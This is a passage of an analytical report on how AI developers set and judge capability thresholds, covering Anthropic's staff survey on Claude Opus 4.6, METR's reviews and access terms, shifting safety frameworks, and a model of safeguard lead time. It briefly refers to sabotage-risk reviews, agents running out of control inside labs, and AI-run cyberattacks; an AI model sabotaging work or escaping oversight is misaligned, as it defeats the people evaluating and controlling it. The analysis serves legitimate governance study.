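In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company (an "L4") within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. That standard was close to the lower AI research level that Anthropic deleted from its policy the same month.

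Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Five of the 16 had at first given other answers. After contacting them, Anthropic concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR's more accurate summary was that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%, and one of the five Anthropic had contacted gave no direct answer.

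METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the survey's design and grades each problem it finds by its effect on Anthropic's argument.

| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | The risk could be anything from 0 to 50% | Significant |
| Staff judged AI's effect on their work and the limits of a model some had barely used | People are poorly calibrated about both | Significant |
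| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | People may feel pressed towards safer answers in conversation | Minor |
| The title and opening line said the survey would help decide on ASL-4, and a table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" | The wording may make answers understate the model | Minor |
| 16 people responded | The sample is small | Minor |

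The first problem is the most damaging, because the survey would have recorded the same unanimous result whether all 16 people had put the chance at 45% or at 1%. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model.

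Better wording would not make people good judges of how AI affects their work. In a METR trial, experienced open-source developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster, but the tools slowed them down.

Even a perfect survey would not have answered METR's objection that research can speed up before full automation. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans chose the direction. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

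METR accepted the low-risk conclusion largely on outside evidence from its own tests and from months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR (2026) had likewise said in March, when it reviewed a separate report on the same model's sabotage risk, that it would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

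That evidence is reasonable for judging a model already on the market, but a developer can't have it on release day. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but its method could have given the same answer about a more dangerous model. To its credit, the company disclosed the follow-ups itself, gave METR the survey questions and warned that such assessments would become much more ambiguous.

### The grey zone

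Karnofsky describes a company as being in the "grey zone" when it can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but cannot make a widely convincing case that it is high. His example is Anthropic, which activated ASL-3 in May 2025. More than nine months later, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable work that included a well-resourced randomized trial with results yet to come.

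In 2023, Karnofsky imagined a single risk threshold that a company would cross early enough to avoid serious harm, but late enough that a public alarm had a realistic chance of leading to action. He now considers that a mistake, because the level of risk at which a company should become careful may be far below the level at which it can convince anyone else.

A model in the grey zone can draw criticism both that thresholds are too low and that they are too late. Its developer is filtering biology questions without proof that the model is dangerous, and is also selling a model that it cannot show to be safe.

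Karnofsky expects companies to stay in the zone for a long time, and argues that pausing alone while inside it would look like crying wolf. Barnett and Thiergart see the same weakness in tests but treat a positive result as the latest point at which someone must act, so they consider waiting for proof a mistake. They disagree with Karnofsky about whether a false alarm is worse than acting too late. His view rests partly on a political judgment that a pause by one company would achieve little while its rivals carried on, and better tests would not change that judgment.

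How long the zone lasts varies by field. OpenAI was still in it for biology 14 months after its first High rating, but needed only 25 days to leave it for Critical in cybersecurity, where a safe laboratory experiment can settle the question.

No such experiment is available for Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below that threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under a cannot-rule-out standard, those judgments would have been strong grounds for treating the threshold as crossed.

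### Buffers and early warnings

One remedy is to act when a model shows a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Google's alert thresholds work this way, and so did Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the mild ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so that a model gains both between two rounds of tests. A single improvement, such as better software around the model, may also raise both abilities at once.

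Their paper dates from 2024, and developers' warnings have since been more accurate than it might suggest. Anthropic warned about its next model in February 2025, and OpenAI warned about biology that same month and about cybersecurity that November. All three warnings came true within five months. Staff based these forecasts on rising scores and didn't need a proven buffer. The improvement they were forecasting was also gradual, which made it easier to predict. OpenAI based its finding that it could not rule out Critical for Astra on tests it had run over the previous few days.

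### Letting outsiders in

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to prefer one answer, but its findings depend on what the developer lets it see. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied primarily on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. It added a few tests of its own and background from earlier work. Anthropic then reported that the new models' effect on its research was in line with current trends and cited METR's findings as consistent with that. METR's agreement was less independent than it sounded because METR had worked mostly from Anthropic's information.

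Three weeks later, METR (2026) ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 and stated that it had not aimed to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers who see METR's name in a system card could easily assume that it had checked compliance.

METR got much deeper access for its study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. The table compares the terms of METR's access over a year.

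| Period | Subject | What METR could use | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | An evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| March to April 2026 | Anthropic's February risk report | A non-public supplement with the survey questions and some monitoring results | Anthropic could veto the review, but published no redactions in it |
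| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Ten business days of access to each model, plus some information from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final text |
| August to October 2026 | The pace of research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had |

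The difference in depth affected what METR could conclude. In September, METR observed that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers and was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. When METR (2026) published these observations in November, it referred readers to the longer study, which estimated a doubled pace. The two findings concern different questions, but only the estimate bears on Anthropic's threshold, and it could not have come from ten days with a model.

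Deep access did not remove the ambiguity, however, and people who have seen the same data can still disagree about whether 1.97 counts as two. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Redaction also seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might run out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found no important redactions beyond those it marked. The heavy redactions were in the study of how Anthropic was speeding up its research, which its rivals would want to know.

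Outside evaluators' access also remains voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed one section because Anthropic had agreed to the wider study. Even an evaluator with access has to trust what people at the company tell it. In a 2025 pilot review, METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it thought its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

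### Measuring real use

The last remedy is to look at what models do in ordinary work. METR recommended that Anthropic track indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which could show a change before staff noticed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview already used the company's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index to track the pace of improvement. That pace is harder to saturate than a single test, though the index still needs benchmarks that the newest models have not mastered.

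Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt a gain that large.

Counting output avoids relying on self-reports, but it doesn't measure what the output is worth. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate from Anthropic's published figures how much faster its researchers have become, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The answer depends on how much coding relies on other work. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking and planning that AI cannot speed up. Even instant coding could then at most double their output. If a company's code output more than doubles, either the assumption is wrong or staff are writing code that they would not have bothered with before.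 Someone who replied to Kwa had experienced the second possibility, with a team that could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as it used to.

Evidence from real use is a poor test for weapons thresholds, because the clearest sign that a model helps people make weapons is that someone has used it to make one. It is a better test for AI research thresholds, since a developer uses its models internally before selling them and can track its own progress as it happens. Outsiders, however, must rely on records that only the company holds.

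## Do commercial and reputational incentives shape where thresholds are placed?

A developer's incentives matter because outsiders cannot fully check its tests, and companies keep the most informative evidence about AI research to themselves. Those incentives could affect three decisions. A developer could set a threshold at a level it does not expect to reach soon, judge a close case to fall below an existing threshold, or acknowledge that a model has crossed one but require little of itself in response. Critics often treat these as one problem, but the evidence for each differs a lot.

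### What a crossing costs and what it can bring

Crossing a capability threshold burdens a developer most when its safeguards aren't ready, as OpenAI found with Astra. Biology filters are less of a burden, though they still frustrate customers and take up engineers' time.

Under Anthropic's old policy, the next thresholds would have restricted the company far more. Karnofsky thought it could meet their security requirements in time only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by releasing its models only in very limited settings. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky also expected that pausing alone would help the company's rivals raise money and recruit staff.

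Later crossings of the same threshold cost developers much less because most safeguards carry over from one model to the next. Developers' reluctance should therefore be greatest at a threshold that no model has crossed yet.

A developer also benefits from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, because it gains a reputation for candour and publicity for a powerful model. The declaration may protect the company from later accusations that it hid a danger from customers or investors, though a plaintiff could use it as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

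If commercial and reputational incentives matter, developers should readily declare that a model has crossed a threshold when their safeguards are already running, and delay when a declaration would force them to stop. Most of the record fits this pattern, since safeguards were running when Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex launched. But a conscientious company would also build its safeguards early, so the dates alone can't show whether incentives mattered. Anthropic, for example, says it acted early with Opus 4 so that it could test and refine the protections before it needed them.

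### Testimony about pressure

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy, published an account of the pressure on the day the February 2026 rewrite came out. He wrote that staff knew declaring a model over the next threshold for biology or AI research could do the company great damage and bring little visible benefit to the public. He felt there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track, but he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

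The admission is more valuable than the reassurance. It casts doubt on judgments that Anthropic had published, which a company's employee has little reason to do. It also supports the rewrite that Karnofsky had been urging since February 2025, because if heavy consequences distort judgment, the obvious remedy is to reduce them. People under pressure to reach a conclusion are poorly placed to say whether the pressure affected their calls.

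His account concerns the higher thresholds. At the lower biology threshold, where Anthropic thought it could meet the requirement, it applied ASL-3 protections without proof that the model needed them. The company may simply have been more cautious there, but a company that weighed the burden of declaring a threshold crossed would behave the same way.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI describe the same incentive and largely accept Anthropic's reasoning. They point out that reluctance to declare that a threshold has been crossed could mislead the public about the risk. They also identify a second incentive, in the clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals lacked them. A company relying on that clause would have reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

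One possible sign of commercial and reputational pressure in the public record is Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. This could have biased the result even if nobody intended it to.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that an unnamed safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted in February 2024 that voluntary policies would work until companies got close to human-level AI and competitive pressure took over.

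### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI replaced its framework on 15 April 2025, the same month it released o3 and o4-mini and three months before it first treated a model as High. The new version dropped the Low and Medium levels, stopped tracking persuasion, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies its choice of which risks to track with five criteria. OpenAI tracks a risk if there is a plausible path to the harm, tests can measure the ability, the harm is severe, people could not already cause it with existing tools, and the damage is either immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations.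 It said that nuclear weapons were hard to study outside a classified setting and that would-be builders face large physical obstacles.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework had made testing models for their ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. The Decoder noted that the framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave a more mixed assessment. It praised the attention to misaligned models used inside the company and the more sensible way the framework fitted tests and safeguards together. But it objected that OpenAI rarely said how much assurance its safeguards had to provide, and raised concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity.

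Dropping persuasion spared OpenAI a set of tests at every launch, but it does not look like an attempt to avoid crossing a threshold, since no model seemed close to the old High level. Persuasiveness is not always harmful. Fortune mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbot conversations led people to question conspiracy theories. However, OpenAI later included a section on harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, so it seems willing to cover the subject when regulators want it to.

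OpenAI also deleted a rare numerical test for cybersecurity, a doubling of attackers' productivity, that was in its 2023 framework. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says the reason for the removal is unknown. But the test belonged to the Medium level, and OpenAI did explain why it deleted that level, so the removal has a more innocent explanation than critics have allowed.

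OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. That update was late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that a rewrite was in progress, eleven days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Rewriting a rule while a model may be crossing it invites suspicion. In OpenAI's favour, it announced the possible crossing under the old wording, although it could have changed the wording first.

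### Anthropic's security footnote, May 2025

The most suspiciously timed change was to a footnote in Anthropic's policy. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new edition excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them.

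Anthropic called this a minor revision because its biology threat model was more about novices than thieves. Critics replied that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it, and might have been violating its own policy before the change. They also doubted that the change was small. Anthropic counted any insider with access to systems that process the model's weights as sophisticated, and did not say how many employees that covered. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that prepares less for insider threats may also be more vulnerable to outsiders.

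Karnofsky thought only the narrower standard was realistic, which supports the critics more than the word "minor" does. The requirement was therefore narrowed to a level Anthropic could reach just before it first applied. Nothing published shows that Anthropic was ever in breach, and the argument about novices is reasonable for the biology threshold. It is weaker for AI research, which ASL-3 security was also meant to cover, because a rival or a state would have strong reason to steal a model that speeds up research.

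### The missing ASL-4 tests

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the policy had thresholds for ASL-4 but no such tests, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that day.

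An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 edition, which had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic also said it had defined thresholds for the next level and had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. A reader added that the company had replaced the old promise with one to review its thresholds whenever it moved up a level, and had recorded the change in the changelog of the March 2025 edition. That edition took effect seven weeks before Opus 4 launched.

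Anthropic listed the change at the foot of a changelog, so the charge that it hid the change is weak, though few people read that far. The change still removed a safeguard, because without tests fixed in advance, the company chose how to test for the next capability level while judging a model against it. But tests quickly become too easy for new models, and a set written in 2023 might have been useless by 2025.

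The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on such changes, was behind schedule in appointing directors. It was due to have appointed three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in all.

### The cyber category

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite also removed every reference to cyber operations. The previous edition had described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as worrying, but had listed it only as something under active assessment. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not explain the removal, and suggests that the company may have come to think such attacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

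The timing was odd because OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity that same month. Jackson and colleagues also recount that in November 2025, Anthropic's investigators had described a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

The commercial motive is less obvious than the timing suggests. The old entry set no safeguards, so deleting it saved Anthropic nothing immediately, but the company avoided a future duty to write a cyber threshold and declare when a model had crossed it. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the law covers a risk that the voluntary policy no longer does, and the companies address that risk in documents written for regulators. Anthropic's document is its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which was in place before the rewrite and sets out tiers of risk for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

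### Changes without reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic explained most of the revisions to their safety frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found several places where commitments had become weaker or vaguer without a stated reason.

In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, a month after releasing Grok 4, xAI had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several others, including a promise to notify law enforcement.

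Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2025, replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one that has none. It also removed a number from the threshold for AI research. Version 2.0 had described AI development speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to historical rates. A company improving its models at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic would have been right at the 2x mark, but under the new wording it could argue either way about whether it had reached the threshold.

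Stelling and colleagues are cautious about inferring motive, since a company can simplify a public document while tightening what it does internally. The law may also encourage vagueness, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, and a precise promise is much easier to break than one that contains the word "may". A public finding that they broke their own safety rules would matter more to these companies than the fine, which is trivial for them.

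Jackson and colleagues worry that terms such as "meaningful" and "significant" could produce thresholds that keep shifting as models improve. This is the subtlest way for incentives to affect where thresholds are placed, because a developer can raise a threshold without editing the text, by reading "significant" a little more strictly each year.

### Clauses about rivals

Several frameworks let a developer relax if its competitors are less careful. These clauses have become broader over time.

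| Framework | When the developer may relax | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | The developer's AI would help to prevent it |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic makes the case for regulation to the US government |
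| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms this rigorously, admits the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The extra risk compared with rivals' models can help to justify a release | Version 2.0 had no such provision |
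| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Stronger safeguards apply only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve any risk report that relies partly on the comparison with rivals |

As GovAI explains, the last row reflects a change in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could loosen them if others fell short. Now it starts from looser ones and raises them if others do the same. In theory, both policies could lead to the same safeguards, but under the new one they stay looser if no company moves first. Anthropic also added a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards where the cost is comparable, which makes stricter safeguards more likely.

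OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed, but they still leave a good deal of room to weaken safeguards. Suppose a careful developer's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. The careful developer could drop to 61% and remain "more protective". It would have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully risen, but it could argue that anyone it used to block can now go to the rival. A third company that compares its new model with what is already available might then conclude that its model adds little and crosses no threshold, and none of the three would have broken a rule.

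OpenAI may not need the clause. It lists the baseline risk from other companies' models among the factors its safety advisers consider when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore affect an ordinary decision without the public admission that the clause requires.

A serious counterargument, close to the one Anthropic gave for its February rewrite, is that a developer that holds to a fixed standard alone may lose its place to less careful rivals. Stelling and colleagues report this argument from the Frontier Model Forum and suggest that some coordination may be necessary, which seems right. Each company's clause is a sensible response to a real problem, but together the clauses tie everyone's standard to that of the least careful developer with a comparable model.

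Anthropic changed its policy without ever invoking its clause. Karnofsky feared that invoking it would not alarm anyone, and that other companies would conclude they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

### A lighter penalty, then a declaration

Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause on 24 February 2026. On 10 November it declared that it had met its AI research threshold. The old policy would then have required ASL-4 security, but the declaration instead committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that GovAI describes as non-binding. Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier once a finding no longer carried excessive consequences, and these events seem to confirm his prediction.

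The declaration also seems to reflect ordinary growth in ability. METR published its central estimate of a doubled pace five days earlier, so Anthropic may have had little choice. The lighter rules did not immediately make Anthropic more candid. In August, six months after it rewrote its safety policy, its public risk report was still more reassuring about the pace of research than the private version. The filing gave Anthropic another motive to disclose, because a company about to sell shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out a material risk. That may have influenced Anthropic more than any change to the safety policy.

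Other thresholds offer a rough comparison.

| Threshold and date | What a crossing would require | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novel weapons, June 2026 | Existing kinds of protection across a wider range of uses | Below, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, August 2026 | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards | Cannot rule out, and later confirmed |
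| Anthropic, AI research, November 2026 | Work towards goals in the Roadmap | Met, on a forecast |

Light consequences were not enough to make Anthropic declare the novel-weapons threshold crossed in June. It had revised the wording only weeks earlier, on 26 May, saying that the new wording tracked the danger better but not whether it was harder to meet. Heavy consequences did not stop OpenAI from rating Astra Critical, although it could have used Irregular's tests to justify a lower rating. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and might have suffered badly if someone had later shown that it had understated Astra's abilities. Three cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the consequences of a declaration are one influence among several, and that the fear of being caught can outweigh them.

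On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it deleted its lower AI research threshold, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much as a crossing would have required. Anthropic thus accepted a good part of the consequences without declaring a crossing, which is hard to explain by the cost of the safeguards alone.

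GovAI researchers first reacted badly to the rewrite, but now think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not have kept. They concede that something was lost, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own pledge causes a scandal, while one that publishes a report admitting to high risk and releases the model anyway probably won't. They think the loss is smaller than others do, since they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they are right, the old threshold was less binding than it looked, and Karnofsky felt pressure from a penalty that the company might never have incurred.

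### What developers gain by sounding the alarm

Some critics suspect the opposite, that companies benefit from calling their models dangerous. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. The experts and former government evaluators consulted for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, thought the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were preparing to sell shares and needed capital, and an image as the cautious market leader would help. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

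Raising the alarm also put the companies at odds with a government whose goodwill they need, because President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax.

The suspicion that companies use capability ratings for publicity fits their public statements better than their formal determinations. A company seeking publicity would probably not have described its first High rating in biology as lacking "definitive evidence", or rounded its research acceleration down to less than two. But headlines seldom keep such caveats, and Sam Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex, which advertised the product, also left out the caveats that protect the company in the system card.

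Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected in the same report that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in weapons that already kill people. If that is right, the incentive affects which risks get a threshold at all, before any determination is made about a model. Anthropic's four thresholds and OpenAI's three tracked categories include neither mass surveillance nor military targeting. There is a legitimate reason for the omission, since capability thresholds suit dangers that have not arrived yet. But governments also pay for those uses, and setting thresholds for them would put existing contracts at risk.

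## Can any fixed threshold avoid being too late or too early?

Suppose a developer had no commercial reason to misplace a threshold, and its tests measured ability perfectly. It would still have to choose a level, and there is a general argument that no fixed level can stay right for long. It has three premises:

1. Nobody knows the level of ability at which a given harm becomes possible.
2. Safeguards take time to build, so the threshold has to sit some distance below that level.
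3. The time this distance buys depends on the speed of progress, and the speed changes.

If all three hold, a threshold fixed in advance will come too late under some plausible conditions and too early under others. How much this matters depends on the size of the errors, which a simple model can estimate.

### A model of lead time

The model measures ability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Suppose that some harm becomes possible at a time horizon of 100 hours, that the developer needs 12 months to notice that a model has crossed the threshold and to build the safeguards, and that time horizons double every 7 months. In 12 months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, so the threshold has to be set at 100/3.3, or about 30 hours.

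Now suppose time horizons start to double every 3.5 months. Models then close the same 3.3-fold gap in six months, so the safeguards arrive six months after the harm becomes possible. To restore the 12 months of lead time, the developer would have to set the threshold 2^(12/3.5), or about 11, times below the danger level, at about 9 hours. Halving the doubling time squares the gap needed, from 3.3-fold to about 11-fold. If the developer only doubled the gap, it would get nine and a half months.

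The danger level is also uncertain. Suppose the harm could become possible anywhere between 100 and 1,600 hours. That range spans four doublings, which take 28 months at the slow rate and 14 at the fast one. The table shows how many months would pass between a model crossing each threshold and the harm becoming possible.

| Threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.5 months |
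|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 12 to 40 | 7 to 25 | 6 to 20 |
| 9 hours | 24 to 52 | 15 to 32 | 12 to 26 |

The 9-hour threshold never comes too late in this example, but it could require safeguards more than three years before anyone needed to start building them. A fixed threshold can therefore avoid being late, but only if the developer accepts a long and unpredictable period of unnecessary protection and has correctly guessed the fastest rate and the lowest danger level. Such a period may be acceptable for biology filters, which most customers never notice, but it would be very hard to justify for a halt to training.

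### How well do the premises hold?

The premise about speed has good support. METR (2026), which describes a revised test published that January, reports that time horizons in METR's first dataset, from March 2025, doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. The revised estimate for the period since 2023 is 131 days, or about 4.3 months, as shown in the middle column of the table. Counting only from 2024, growth looked closer to tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At the 131-day rate, a developer that had set a 12-month buffer using the older trend would have had about seven months.

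In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

An error of that size uses up most of a 12-month buffer. If tests put a model at 30 hours when its true time horizon is 70, the model has covered 1.2 of the 1.7 doublings between the threshold and the danger level. The developer has about three and a half months left at the slow rate, and less than two at the fast one. The error cancels out if the developer set the danger level on the same faulty scale, but developers usually set it by reasoning about attackers or research projects, not from METR's tasks. The measurements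 are also weakest for long tasks. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

The trend may overstate practical ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

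If danger depends on messy practical work, a threshold set on benchmark tasks could trigger far too soon. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 35 months at the slow rate. The gap supports the premise that the danger level is uncertain, and suggests that the 16-fold range in the example may be too narrow. It doesn't help a developer choose between the two scales, because nobody knows which one a given harm follows.

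Developers have the most control over the premise about safeguards. If a developer needs only two more months to finish its safeguards, the buffer has to be 1.2-fold at the slow rate and 1.5-fold at the fast one, so speed hardly matters. Anthropic and OpenAI were close to this position when they first crossed their lower biology thresholds, because both had been building filters for months. Preparing early costs money even if the model never becomes dangerous, but it protects against a wrong guess about speed better than moving the threshold does.

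Nobody knows how long some safeguards would take to build. Karnofsky cites RAND's judgment that security able to hold off the best-resourced states is currently impossible and will likely require help from national security agencies. No threshold, however low, can give a company enough time to build a safeguard it does not know how to build.

### Thresholds derived from expected harm

In the model, the danger level is an assumption. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a company or regulator could derive it. The company or regulator would first state how much risk it accepts, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given number of deaths. It would then map the paths from an AI ability to that harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

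This would let society compare dangers in one unit, so that a biology threshold and a cyber threshold permitted similar amounts of harm. It would also account for the likelihood of harm, which developers mostly leave out when they ask what a model could enable. Leaving it out can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model and defences may have improved. But Koessler and colleagues considered risk estimates too unreliable to determine capability thresholds, and recommended using them only to inform those thresholds. They also warned that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

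Two years later, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could all share. For misuse, they multiply three numbers: the attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it.

The method gets furthest in cybersecurity, where there are data on attacks. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure taken from the definition of catastrophe in California's SB 53. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective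 access to about 1.5% of what an open service gives them.

These numbers are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, counted no benefit to defenders, and compared a yearly total with a legal limit for a single incident. But their broad conclusion holds even with large errors. If cybercrime cost only $100 billion, the bottom of the range they cite, the added harm would be nearly $14 billion.

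The calculation also shows that a model's risk depends on who can use it. The same model might be acceptable to use inside a company, questionable to release to vetted customers, and unacceptable to release to anyone with an account. A developer can therefore lower the risk by restricting access, without changing what the model can do.

Anterola and colleagues set their cyber threshold at the point where a model first completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish, within a fixed computing budget. They did not derive it from the harm estimate, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both models had passed the proposed threshold about three months before the paper came out.

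The threshold would have given useful notice that a new kind of ability had arrived, but only about three and a half months' lead. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, and on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its Critical level for Astra. A common threshold would also have helped because the two companies' policies differed. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for the stronger Mythos Preview to cross.

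In biology, Anterola and colleagues could not produce a number because sophisticated modern attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed, or how much harm they do. The paper splits an attack into stages, from the idea to the release, and multiplies the chances of getting through each. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through one stage, perfect advice on all the others still leaves the overall chance at 1% or less. AI has so far helped most with planning and information, and much less with the physical stages that hold attackers back.

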